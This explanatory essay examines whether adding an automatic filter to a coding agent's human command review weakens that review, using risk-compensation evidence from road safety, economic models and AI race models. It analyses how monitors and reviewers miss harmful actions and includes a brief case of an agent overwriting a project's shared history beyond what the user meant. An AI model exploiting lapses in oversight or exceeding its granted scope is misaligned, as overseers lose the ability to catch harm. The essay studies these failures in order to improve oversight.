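# Does adding a safeguard weaken existing oversight? Risk compensation and behavioural substitution, from road safety and vaccination to AI systems

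## What it means for a new safeguard to displace oversight

People often change their behaviour when an activity becomes safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and an inspector may check parts less carefully if a machine has already scanned them. Researchers in road safety, economics and medicine have argued for decades about how much of a safety measure's benefit these changes cancel. The question now arises for AI systems that act on their own, because the companies that build and use them are adding automatic checks alongside human ones, and sometimes in place of them.

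Suppose a software team lets an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) work on its servers. An engineer reads each consequential command and approves or refuses it before the agent can run it. This review is an *oversight practice*, something people regularly do to find and stop errors or harm, like auditing or reading logs. After some months the team adds a filter, a second model that reads every command and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous. The filter is a *safeguard*, a measure that prevents or limits harm, like a seat belt or a vaccine. The engineers still review commands, and whoever signs off on the filter presumably expects two checks to stop more dangerous commands than one would.

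This case closely resembles a real one involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code long asked users to approve commands by hand, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that can take over most of those approvals.

### How the team may respond

The team may use the agent more, running 20,000 actions a month instead of 10,000, some of them overnight, or may let it touch the production database for the first time. This is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk, or using a system more, because one feels better protected. The amount of risky activity (miles driven, contacts made, agent actions run) is the *exposure*. *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* lists equivalents on the road, including extra car trips, novices who now dare to drive, and driving on slippery surfaces. For coding agents, Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now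 the default in Claude Code* (2026) that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the filter ship about 25% more pull requests, which are finished code changes submitted for merging. This figure measures output rather than risk, and the people who switched may already have been heavier users.

Or the engineers may read less. They still click "approve" on every command, but they now glance at it instead of working out what it would delete. Nobody decided that this was acceptable. This is *behavioural substitution*, doing less of an existing check because a new one has been added, and economists call it crowding out. One possible cause is *automation complacency*, in which an engineer pays less attention to a task because a machine that is usually right also handles it. Another is *social loafing*, in which she puts in less effort because others share the task. This could already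 happen when two engineers worked through the same queue. She may also judge, reasonably enough, that her reading now matters less.

In *planned replacement*, the team lead compares the filter with the engineers, concludes that the filter does their work well enough, and deliberately drops the approval step. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it announced that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would start with the filter instead of approval prompts. It published the tests behind the decision and still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Because Anthropic stated its decision openly, others can object to it, for example on the grounds that the company was testing its own product.

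Of these, only behavioural substitution is hidden from the person who approved the filter. Extra exposure shows up in the count of actions and in the computing bill. A planned replacement leaves a record of the decision, with a date and usually a name. When engineers read less, the log still shows one approval per command from the same people. The person who approved the filter assumed that review would go on catching what it used to catch, and little in the records would show her that she was wrong. Approval times might give a hint, if anyone looks at them. To find out, somebody would have to add dangerous-looking commands to the queue and count how many the engineers refuse.

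The literature does not distinguish between these responses. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) uses "risk compensation" for any case in which one protective measure leads people to relax another, which includes most of what economists would call crowding out. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* treats risk compensation and moral hazard as synonyms, but its example is one of behavioural substitution, in which a person stays away from the doctor because she assumes that a search engine is screening her queries and will warn her.

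### Moral hazard

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Lin (2013), a legal scholar writing on climate policy, gives the example of a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves the door unlocked when he steps into the back office. Lin notes that predicting this behaviour assumes the insured person responds rationally to incentives, controls how much care to take, and regards money as adequate compensation for the loss.

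Suppose the agent works on a client's servers and the client pays for whatever it breaks. The team then has less reason to limit the agent or read its commands closely, and either lapse could be moral hazard. But if the agent works on the team's own servers, the team still pays for every deleted database. The filter changes how likely a loss is, but not who bears it. The engineers may still run the agent more and read its commands less. Lin's first assumption doesn't hold for an engineer whose attention drifts, because she isn't responding to an incentive. Moral hazard can also occur without a new safeguard, as when insurance makes people careless.

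Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, make the same distinction about research into reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Many people fear that this research will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and they call this moral hazard. Wagner and Merk argue that moral hazard usually involves two parties, such as an insurer and its customer, and that the fear is really about crowding out. They compare it to a patient who exercises slightly less once a doctor prescribes statins. A first prescription could also frighten the patient into exercising, which they call crowding in. Similarly, an engineer could oversee an agent more closely if the filter's first few blocks showed her what the agent was capable of.

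### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people respond to a safeguard by taking more risk is older than most of the safety regulation it is now applied to. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, wrote in a footnote that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin as before. In 1949 Smeed, quoted in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), accepted that there would nearly always be a tendency of this sort but saw no reason why it should restore exactly the old number of accidents. The economist Sam Peltzman made the argument famous in 1975 with a study of car safety regulation, and Hedlund, in a later lecture to injury-prevention specialists, summarised the theory as saying that people "use up" the added safety through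 riskier actions. Gerald Wilde proposed the name *risk homeostasis* for a stronger version in 1982, according to *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory*. In this version, a feedback loop works like a thermostat, and people adjust their behaviour until they are back at a fixed level of accepted risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI, using seat belts and the riskier driving they may invite to warn against judging an AI system by the quality of its parts, though this is an analogy and not evidence about AI operators.

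Aranguren and colleagues distinguish compensation from homeostasis, which is easily confused with it. Compensation concerns what people do and how that changes the objective risk, whereas homeostasis is the psychological claim that people adjust their behaviour to the risk they perceive. If the team's engineers misjudge the risk, they could hold perceived risk steady while real harm went up or down. Compensation is also a matter of degree, as Smeed recognised, so the useful question is how large it is.

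### Counting the loss

The *catch rate* of a check is the share of harmful cases that it stops. Write r for the catch rate of human review and f for that of the filter. If the two checks work independently, so that a command which gets past one is no likelier than any other harmful command to get past the other, then

harm = exposure × share of harmful cases × (1 − r)(1 − f).

The product (1 − r)(1 − f) is the *residual rate*, the share of harmful cases that pass every check. The *offset share* is the part of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour takes back:

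offset share = (actual harm − expected harm) ÷ (harm before − expected harm),

where expected harm is what would follow if the filter worked and nobody changed their behaviour. At 0% people have given nothing back. At 100% the whole gain is gone, and above 100% harm has risen.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's 10,000 monthly actions would do damage if nobody stopped it, which makes 100 harmful attempts. The engineers catch 60 and miss 40. A filter that catches 80% should then stop 32 of those 40 and leave 8. The expected gain is 32 fewer harmful actions a month, which is the baseline for each later row of the table.

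| Situation | Review (r) | Filter (f) | Actions a month | Residual rate | Harmful actions that get through | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 60% | none | 10,000 | 40% | 40 | n/a |
| Filter added, review unchanged | 60% | 80% | 10,000 | 8% | 8 | 0% |
| Review slips | 20% | 80% | 10,000 | 16% | 16 | 25% |
| Review unchanged, exposure doubles | 60% | 80% | 20,000 | 8% | 16 | 25% |
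| Review stops | 0% | 80% | 10,000 | 20% | 20 | 37.5% |
| Review stops, exposure doubles | 0% | 80% | 20,000 | 20% | 40 | 100% |

A drop in review from 60% to 20% and a doubling of exposure both result in 16 harmful actions and the same offset share. Incident counts alone therefore can't distinguish the two, but the residual rate can, because it doubles when review drops and stays the same when exposure doubles. Doubling exposure also gets twice as much work done, which may be worthwhile even at an offset share of 100%, while reducing review saves the team some reading time.

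Risk homeostasis would predict the outcome in the last row if the engineers judged the risk correctly, but that outcome doesn't prove homeostasis. A team could double its use of the agent because of a deadline and reach the same number by coincidence.

With a filter this strong, less checking cannot by itself raise harm above its old level. Even if the engineers stop reading altogether, 20 harmful actions get through instead of 40. But if f is only 30%, 28 get through with review unchanged, just 12 fewer than before. If review slips, harm passes its old level once r falls below about 43%, and if review stops, 70 harmful actions get through and the offset share is 350%. In general, harm exceeds its old level when r falls below (r₀ − f) ÷ (1 − f), where r₀ is the catch rate of review before the filter was added. That threshold is above zero only if f is less than r₀, so at constant exposure,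 lapsed checking can cause a net loss only when the new safeguard is weaker than the existing oversight.

The same comparison determines whether a planned replacement is sound. Anthropic tested an early version of its filter on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. The filter missed 17% of them, so f was about 83%. Anthropic acknowledged that the switch is arguably a step backwards for people who had been approving every action carefully. By the formula, it is a step backwards for anyone who had been catching more than 83% of such actions, though 52 cases are too few to estimate f precisely.

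*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* has an equivalent measure for roads. The actual change in safety equals the expected change multiplied by one plus a feedback parameter, and the offset share is that parameter with its sign reversed. The chapter allows for positive feedback, where people become more careful than before and the offset share is negative. It also objects to the term "risk compensation" because the name assumes an explanation before anyone has shown what causes the change. This objection is a good one and also applies to the table, since an offset share measures how much of the expected gain was lost without identifying the cause.

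### When the checks are not independent

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the checks fail independently, and real checks often miss the same cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its filter identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent took that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A hurried engineer who remembers asking for a clean-up could easily make the same mistake, although she has the advantage of knowing what she meant, which the filter has to infer.

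With r still at 60% and f at 80%, the result depends heavily on whether the filter and the engineers miss the same actions. If the engineers also miss everything the filter misses, 20 harmful actions get through instead of 8, and the engineers could stop reading without any further loss. If the two never miss the same action, none get through while both are working and 20 get through once the reading stops, an offset share of 50%. The same catch rates are therefore consistent with a review step that adds nothing to the filter and with one whose loss would cancel half the gain from adding the filter.

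A safeguard can also depend on human oversight to work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether its signals lead to timely action such as human review. If the team's filter only raises alerts and leaves the blocking to engineers, and it flags 80% of harmful commands but the engineers follow up only half the alerts, then the alerts lead to 40% of harmful commands being blocked. In that design, f falls as the engineers pay less attention, so the formula understates the loss because it treats f as fixed.

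Anthropic has published counts that allow a rough test of independence. It showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each among ordinary approval prompts, and it ran the same commands past its filter. The testers stopped 143 and the filter stopped 937. Both stopped 137, the filter alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and 110 got past both. If the testers and the filter missed commands independently, about 100 would have got past both, so the product formula only slightly underestimates the total missed. It overestimates the testers' added protection by more, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter let through, or about 5%, compared with nearly 14% of all the commands.

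## What the models predict: partial, full and more than full offset

How much an engineer's reading declines once a filter is in place, and how much more her team then uses the agent, depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Economists usually model such choices by assuming that people weigh these gains and losses and pick the best option they have. The models show what follows from their assumptions rather than measuring what people do, and fairly small changes to those assumptions can turn a partial offset into a full one, or into a net increase in harm.

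### Checking less

Take the engineer who reviews an agent's commands. Let L be the loss she expects if nothing stops the harmful ones, and suppose, as in the accounting formula, that her catch rate r and the filter's catch rate f are independent. Reading takes effort, and each further gain in her catch rate costs more than the last, so let the cost be ar²/2, where a is larger the harder the commands are to review. She then minimises

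ar²/2 + L(1 − r)(1 − f).

A small increase in r costs her ar per unit in effort and saves L(1 − f) per unit in expected loss. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

r = (L/a)(1 − f).

This is an illustration made up for the purpose and not a published model. Set L/a to 0.6, so that she catches 60% of harmful commands without a filter. The residual rate is then

(1 − r)(1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.2f − 0.6f².

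| Filter (f) | Review (r) | Residual rate | Residual rate if review stayed at 60% | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 40% | n/a | n/a |
| 1/6 | 50% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 125% |
| 1/3 | 40% | 40% | 26.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| 80% | 12% | 17.6% | 8% | 30% |

A weak filter therefore raises harm slightly, with the peak at f = 1/6, and a strong one lowers it a lot even though the engineer has almost stopped reading. The offset share here is 1.5(1 − f), so it shrinks steadily as the filter improves. The net loss also depends on what share of harmful commands the engineer caught before the filter was added. If she caught half or fewer, no filter could raise harm in this model.

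The engineer gains in every row. At f = 1/6 the harm rises by about 4%, but her cost of effort falls by about 30%, and the sum of that cost and the expected loss falls. If L includes all the damage a bad command does, the team has made a sensible trade. If some of the damage falls on customers she leaves out of L, she may be saving herself time while increasing their losses.

The prediction changes with the cost curve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's drafts for errors. Each extra minute of checking has the same probability of finding an error, if one remains, and the worker stops when another minute would take more time than it is expected to save. Lijo shows that the same share of drafts then goes out with an error however good the AI is, until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile and the worker stops altogether. In his example,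 finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

Lijo considers better AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter that removes errors before the worker sees the draft. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker checks each draft for about 12 minutes and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. With a filter that removes 80% of the errors, the worker checks each draft for only about 4 minutes and 0.85% still go out with an error, so the offset is exactly 100%. The result improves only if the filter removes more than about 91% of the errors, at which point the worker has stopped checking.

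The two calculations disagree because they make different assumptions about how long the last few errors take to find. In Lijo's model, this time rises so steeply that a worker who eases off saves a great deal of it, which exactly offsets the filter's contribution. Lijo acknowledges that this exact balance depends on the assumed curve and that the share of errors that escape changes under other curves. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether the offset is above or below 100% without measurements of how quickly engineers find dangerous commands as they spend longer looking.

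Heavier use can offset more of a safeguard's benefit. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer spends no effort on a draft whose perceived risk falls below a threshold, and a crowded queue raises the threshold by making the reviewer's time more valuable. If a team doubles its use of the agent after adding a filter, the queue also doubles unless the filter removes commands from it. The engineers may then read less even if their trust in the filter hasn't changed. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), better screening halves a review agency's error rate but applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

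An employer could try paying supervisors to stay vigilant, but according to *Flow-by-Flow*, Bastani and Cachon show that the pay needed rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The same is true in the illustration above, where the employer would have to make an engineer care five times as much about each loss to keep her at 60% alongside a filter that catches 80%.

### When a safeguard makes review easier

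The filter may change how hard the engineer's reading is, as well as how much it matters, for example by ranking commands by risk or stating what each one would delete. Suppose it catches a third of harmful commands and also halves a, the difficulty of review. She then catches 80% of the harmful commands that reach her, up from 60%, and the residual rate drops to 13%. With review unchanged it would have been 27%, so the offset share is −100%, and the team gets twice the gain it expected. Her catch rate rises whenever a falls by a larger proportion than the filter's own catch rate. This condition could be easier to meet with a modest filter and a good display than with a strong filter.

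Similarly, in Lijo's model, making checking easier reduces the number of errors that get through, and it also makes longer checking worthwhile for a worker who was barely checking. There is some evidence that people respond this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of people who accept incorrect AI output. Participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

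However, a tool that directs attention to some dangers may direct it away from others. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models safety engineers who read an AI's list of hazards before making their own. The list shapes what they count as a hazard, and checking it takes time they could have spent looking for hazards it misses. Engineers may also drop a hazard they found themselves because the AI didn't list it, and managers who see how fast the AI works may allow less time. Siddique multiplies these effects, so several moderate ones produce a large loss. If the engineers do their own analysis before anyone combines it with the AI's, only the time pressure remains. The effect sizes are Siddique's estimates, including the guess that engineers spend 60–70% of their effort verifying the AI's output.

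The filter's effect therefore depends on the kind of help it gives the engineers. If the filter already blocks what it flags, human review adds protection only on the commands it lets through. Highlighting the flagged commands would raise the engineers' catch rate on commands that are already blocked, and might lower it on the rest. Explaining every command, flagged or not, is more likely to produce the favourable case.

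### When mistakes are cheap to undo

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply similar reasoning to the designers of agent systems. An agent often has to judge whether its user wants an action, and designers choose how confident it must be to act without asking. Asking too often annoys people and trains them to click through. If the system can automatically reverse a failed step, for instance by releasing a reserved budget, Bhatia and Neuman suspect that designers will lower the required confidence and let the agent guess more, because a wrong guess does the designers little harm. They call this moral hazard, since other people bear the burden of the failures and the constant reversals.

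In the reviewer illustration, a rollback that recovers a share f of the damage has the same effect as a filter with catch rate f, because L and 1 − f enter only as a product. A rollback that recovers a sixth of the damage would therefore raise total losses slightly, and one that recovers 80% would more than halve them. Real rollbacks don't recover the same share of the damage from every action. A designer who sets one confidence level for all actions, because most are reversible, also lowers it for the few that aren't, such as paying a non-refundable deposit. Bhatia and Neuman still want automatic recovery, but propose that each reversal permanently count against the agent that caused it. They present the loss of care as a hypothesis and haven't measured it.

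### Taking more risk

The economist Phil Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out how far a developer would push a dangerous technology as other people make it safer. He sets aside the possibility that the developer cuts its own safety work in response, which he classes as crowding out. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and then an AI lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. The probability of survival is

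P = exp(−C/S),

so survival is certain if the lab deploys nothing dangerous, falls as capability rises, and falls more slowly when there has been more safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The lab maximises exp(−C/S)(C + k). Setting the derivative to zero gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k,

with C = 0 whenever S is below k.

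If k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 61%. Outsiders then double their safety work to S = 4. If the lab kept C at 1, the probability of survival would rise to 78%, but the lab chooses C = 3 and the probability falls to 47%. The offset share is nearly 180%. The extra safety work has made a catastrophe more likely, even though the lab knows all the probabilities and makes no mistake.

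Trammell explains this by comparing safety work to a price cut. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, so each unit of capability now causes half the proportional loss of survival. The lab adds capability until the proportional gain from one more unit, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss of survival, 1/S. When S doubles, C + k must double too. Because k is fixed, C more than doubles if k is positive, and the risk rises. If k were zero, C would exactly double and the chance of survival would stay at 37% whatever S was. The offset is less than full only if k is negative, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

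The result depends on the lab always benefiting from more capability. Trammell also considers a case in which the lab gains nothing from capability beyond some limit. Suppose the limit is C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
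| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the limit, survival is U-shaped as safety work increases. It falls while the lab still has more capability to gain and rises once the lab has all it wants, because further safety work no longer encourages it to take more. Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Making them safe enough to use therefore increased the number of crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

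A commenter on the post objected that AI developers may not be on the falling part of the curve. The commenter argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", in which developers hold back a lot because they worry about safety. If they are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety work, so it simply helps. The commenter thought this was the current situation and might remain so. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected restraint to become more common once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He also said he didn't know whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI.

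The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the dispute partly about how developers actually behave. A developer that withholds a finished model because it lacks adequate protections is showing restraint, and better protections would presumably lead it to release the model. The exchange was in 2024, so the commenter's description of developers may no longer hold. The commenter also pointed out that much safety work, such as testing what a model can do, informs people about the risk without directly reducing it. Trammell accepted that such work is less likely to be offset.

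He doesn't expect more than full offset to be common in practice. The conditions for it often don't hold, and people take time to respond to a safeguard, so the risk is lower until they do. The delay also makes the offset hard to measure, because it won't show up in a study that ends too soon.

### Wrong beliefs about the safeguard

In Trammell's model, risk compensation can occur even when people judge their safety correctly, although it is often explained by saying that a safeguard makes people feel safer than they are. Such errors can still change the size of the compensation. In the earlier example, where safety work doubles from S = 2 to S = 4, a lab that wrongly believes the new level is 8 chooses C = 7, and the probability of survival drops to 17%. A lab that doesn't notice the improvement keeps C at 1 and gets the full benefit, a survival probability of 78%. Trammell therefore suggests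 preferring safety work whose effect people underestimate.

The error about the *improvement* matters most here. A lab that always believes there has been twice as much safety work as there really has will take far too much risk both before and after the work doubles, and its chance of survival falls from 22% to 17%. But the extra safety work still changes the risk in the same direction as before.

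The engineer reading commands can make the same mistake. If the filter catches 30% of harmful commands and she knows it, she cuts her own catch rate to 42%, and the share that gets past both checks hardly changes from 40%. If she thinks the filter catches 80% when it still catches only 30%, she cuts her own rate to 12%, and the share that gets past both rises to about 62%.

Lijo calculates how much time such a mistake loses for a worker who checks drafts. A worker who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested this on AI reviewers checking AI-written financial briefs. When he told a reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it a rate ten times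 too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The test is weak evidence about people because it used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, but it does show the predicted loss coming from reduced checking.

### Rival developers

The lab in Trammell's model has no competitors. Earlier models include competitors, and in several of them firms cut safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Armstrong and co-authors in which a firm can improve its chance of winning a race by cutting safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

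Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, model firms that can trade safety for performance. A safety breakthrough lets a firm have more safety at every level of performance. If each firm kept its performance the same, every system would become safer. But a firm that uses some of the gain to increase performance is more likely to beat the others, so every firm has a reason to do this. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that this competition can wipe out the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

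The model also has an equivalent of Trammell's limit, a point at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Firms at that point can't turn a safety gain into more performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, since those firms are already at the limit, while somewhat careful firms can still become less careful.

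Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree about how likely more than full offset is. Modeling Cooperation calls it an edge case, highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a particular rule for who wins and a safety improvement that works at all levels of performance. Trammell regards it as the normal result when a developer values life without AI above a catastrophe and is far from the limit. But his formula assumes the kind of safety improvement that Modeling Cooperation finds restrictive: more safety work allows proportionally more capability at the same risk, however capable the system already is. Whether more than full offset is likely therefore depends partly on the safeguard. A method that makes today's coding agents safer but fails on much stronger systems wouldn't make it more attractive to build those systems. Trammell recommends such work, other things being equal.

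Rivalry therefore gives competitors a further reason to turn safety into performance, though doing so benefits them less as a group than individually. Dafoe, a co-author of the model, points out that anything that improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces the others' chances, so together they invest too much in winning. A catastrophe would also hurt everyone, but the developer that risked it counts only its own share of the loss.

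*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two effects in a model of three labs, each of which chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main scenario, the labs race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research effort would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, only reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 54%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't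 slow the race.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs raced at that speed. His model still implies some risk compensation. A lab slows down only if an extra month of delay reduces the danger enough to be worth it. A safeguard that cut the danger by the same proportion at every speed would make each month of delay less valuable, giving the labs a reason to go faster.

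Competition doesn't always push this way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing for a risky technology and finds that, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and whether cheaper computing power leads to more safety depends on which of the two grows faster with spending. People may also respond to their position in a race in ways that these models leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) measured how pairs of participants behaved in a simplified race game and found that falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option.

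### Does safety only postpone a worse failure?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, give an argument in which safety measures do harm even if nobody takes more risk in response. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall from higher up. It would be kinder to refuse. The three philosophers think AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises:

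1. A serious AI failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. If an action is expected to make things worse, one shouldn't do it.

The premises imply that one shouldn't provide safety measures. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion is asked to say which premise is false.

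Premise 1 is the most doubtful. If failure isn't certain, a safeguard can change whether it happens at all, not only when it happens and how bad it is. Suppose failure is certain without the safeguard and does 4 units of damage, but a failure with the safeguard would do 6. The safeguard is still worth having if it brings the chance of ever failing below two-thirds.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety will never be good enough. It depends on fallible people, perfection gets harder the closer one comes to it, and even if safety and danger keep pace on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety. These are good reasons to expect imperfect safety, but imperfect safety makes failure certain only if the danger continues indefinitely and the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A risk of 10% in the first year that halves every year after gives about a 19% chance of ever failing. In Gan's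 model, the danger ends once the most capable systems arrive under control. That assumption may be optimistic, but premise 1 rules it out entirely. Cappelen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, because a superintelligent system might ignore people. An Armageddon is worse than the 10,000 deaths in premise 1, so this isn't a contradiction, but the same caution seems to apply to both.

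Premise 2 is plausible for measures that only prevent failures, but less plausible for measures that limit the damage, such as a sandbox that keeps an agent away from anything important. Cappelen and colleagues argue that limiting the damage runs into the same obstacles as preventing failures, and may also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. In another climbing example, however, they concede that climbing higher with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", because the handles make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Many real safeguards are more like handles than chalk. An access limit on a coding agent, for example, prevents some mistakes and reduces the damage from the rest.

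Premise 3 can be true without any risk compensation. If AI keeps getting more powerful anyway, then delaying the first failure means that AI is more powerful when it happens. Compensation would strengthen the premise, and Cappelen and colleagues mention one way this could happen, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding and develops faster. But the premise is false for safety measures that hold back capability. A rule that a lab may not train a stronger model until it passes certain tests could lower the power of AI at the first failure, even if it also delayed that failure. The premise also concerns only the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city, where only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because it is now on the town, but saving it is still plainly right. They accept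 this, but answer that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters are unavoidable. That answer also weakens premise 1.

Premise 4 is hard to fault if "worse" counts everything, including the benefits of AI before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues regard those benefits as too speculative to rely on. They also exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time. By the same test, the argument applies to a filter on a coding agent only if the filter helps AI become more powerful before a serious failure that would have happened anyway.

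## Road and product safety regulation: studies of populations and drivers

Researchers have argued longest about how much of a safeguard's benefit people give back when the measurements come from American roads. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In a 1975 study, Peltzman examined how many lives these standards had saved.

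### Peltzman's projection

To estimate how many people would have died without the standards, Peltzman related the death rate to economic and other variables and used that relationship to project deaths. He then compared the projection with the deaths that occurred. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which means the offset share was about 100%.

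According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, because a seat belt protects a driver who goes faster but not the pedestrian he hits. Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about drivers' behaviour in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, saying that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

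*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with his reply, argues that he chose some of the variables behind his projection arbitrarily, that some were correlated with one another, and that he left out important factors. When the critics rebuilt his equations for the trend over time, they found them too unstable to use for prediction. They also found that his cross-sectional comparisons conflicted with the trend results on important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers didn't match those drivers' actual involvement in accidents. Another reanalysis found numerous errors in his data and showed that his model failed to predict death rates even for years before the standards.

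An unstable projection is a serious problem because small changes in it can greatly change the estimated offset share. Suppose a model projects 100 deaths without the standards, the standards should prevent 10% of deaths, and 100 people die. The offset looks complete. But if there would actually have been 110 deaths without the standards, the standards should have prevented 11 and left 99. The 100 actual deaths then imply that only 1 of those 11 prevented deaths was offset, or about 9%.

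Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, relied on differences between cars instead. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and controlled for the type of regulation and the type and age of the vehicle. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, which is the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years.

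His result doesn't rule out some extra risk-taking. Better brakes can prevent collisions with pedestrians, so these collisions could fall even if drivers became a little less careful. Drivers of new cars may also differ from drivers of old ones in ways that the controls miss.

According to Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, "many researchers" still believed that the standards had failed. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found that the standards had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour. Since Garbacz kept the basic model, Peltzman's result seems to have depended heavily on the data he used.

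### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law, which is better than comparing with a projection. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected belt use and traffic deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, by which time every state except New Hampshire had a law. They analysed deaths of car occupants separately from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a seat belt can affect only by changing how someone else drives.

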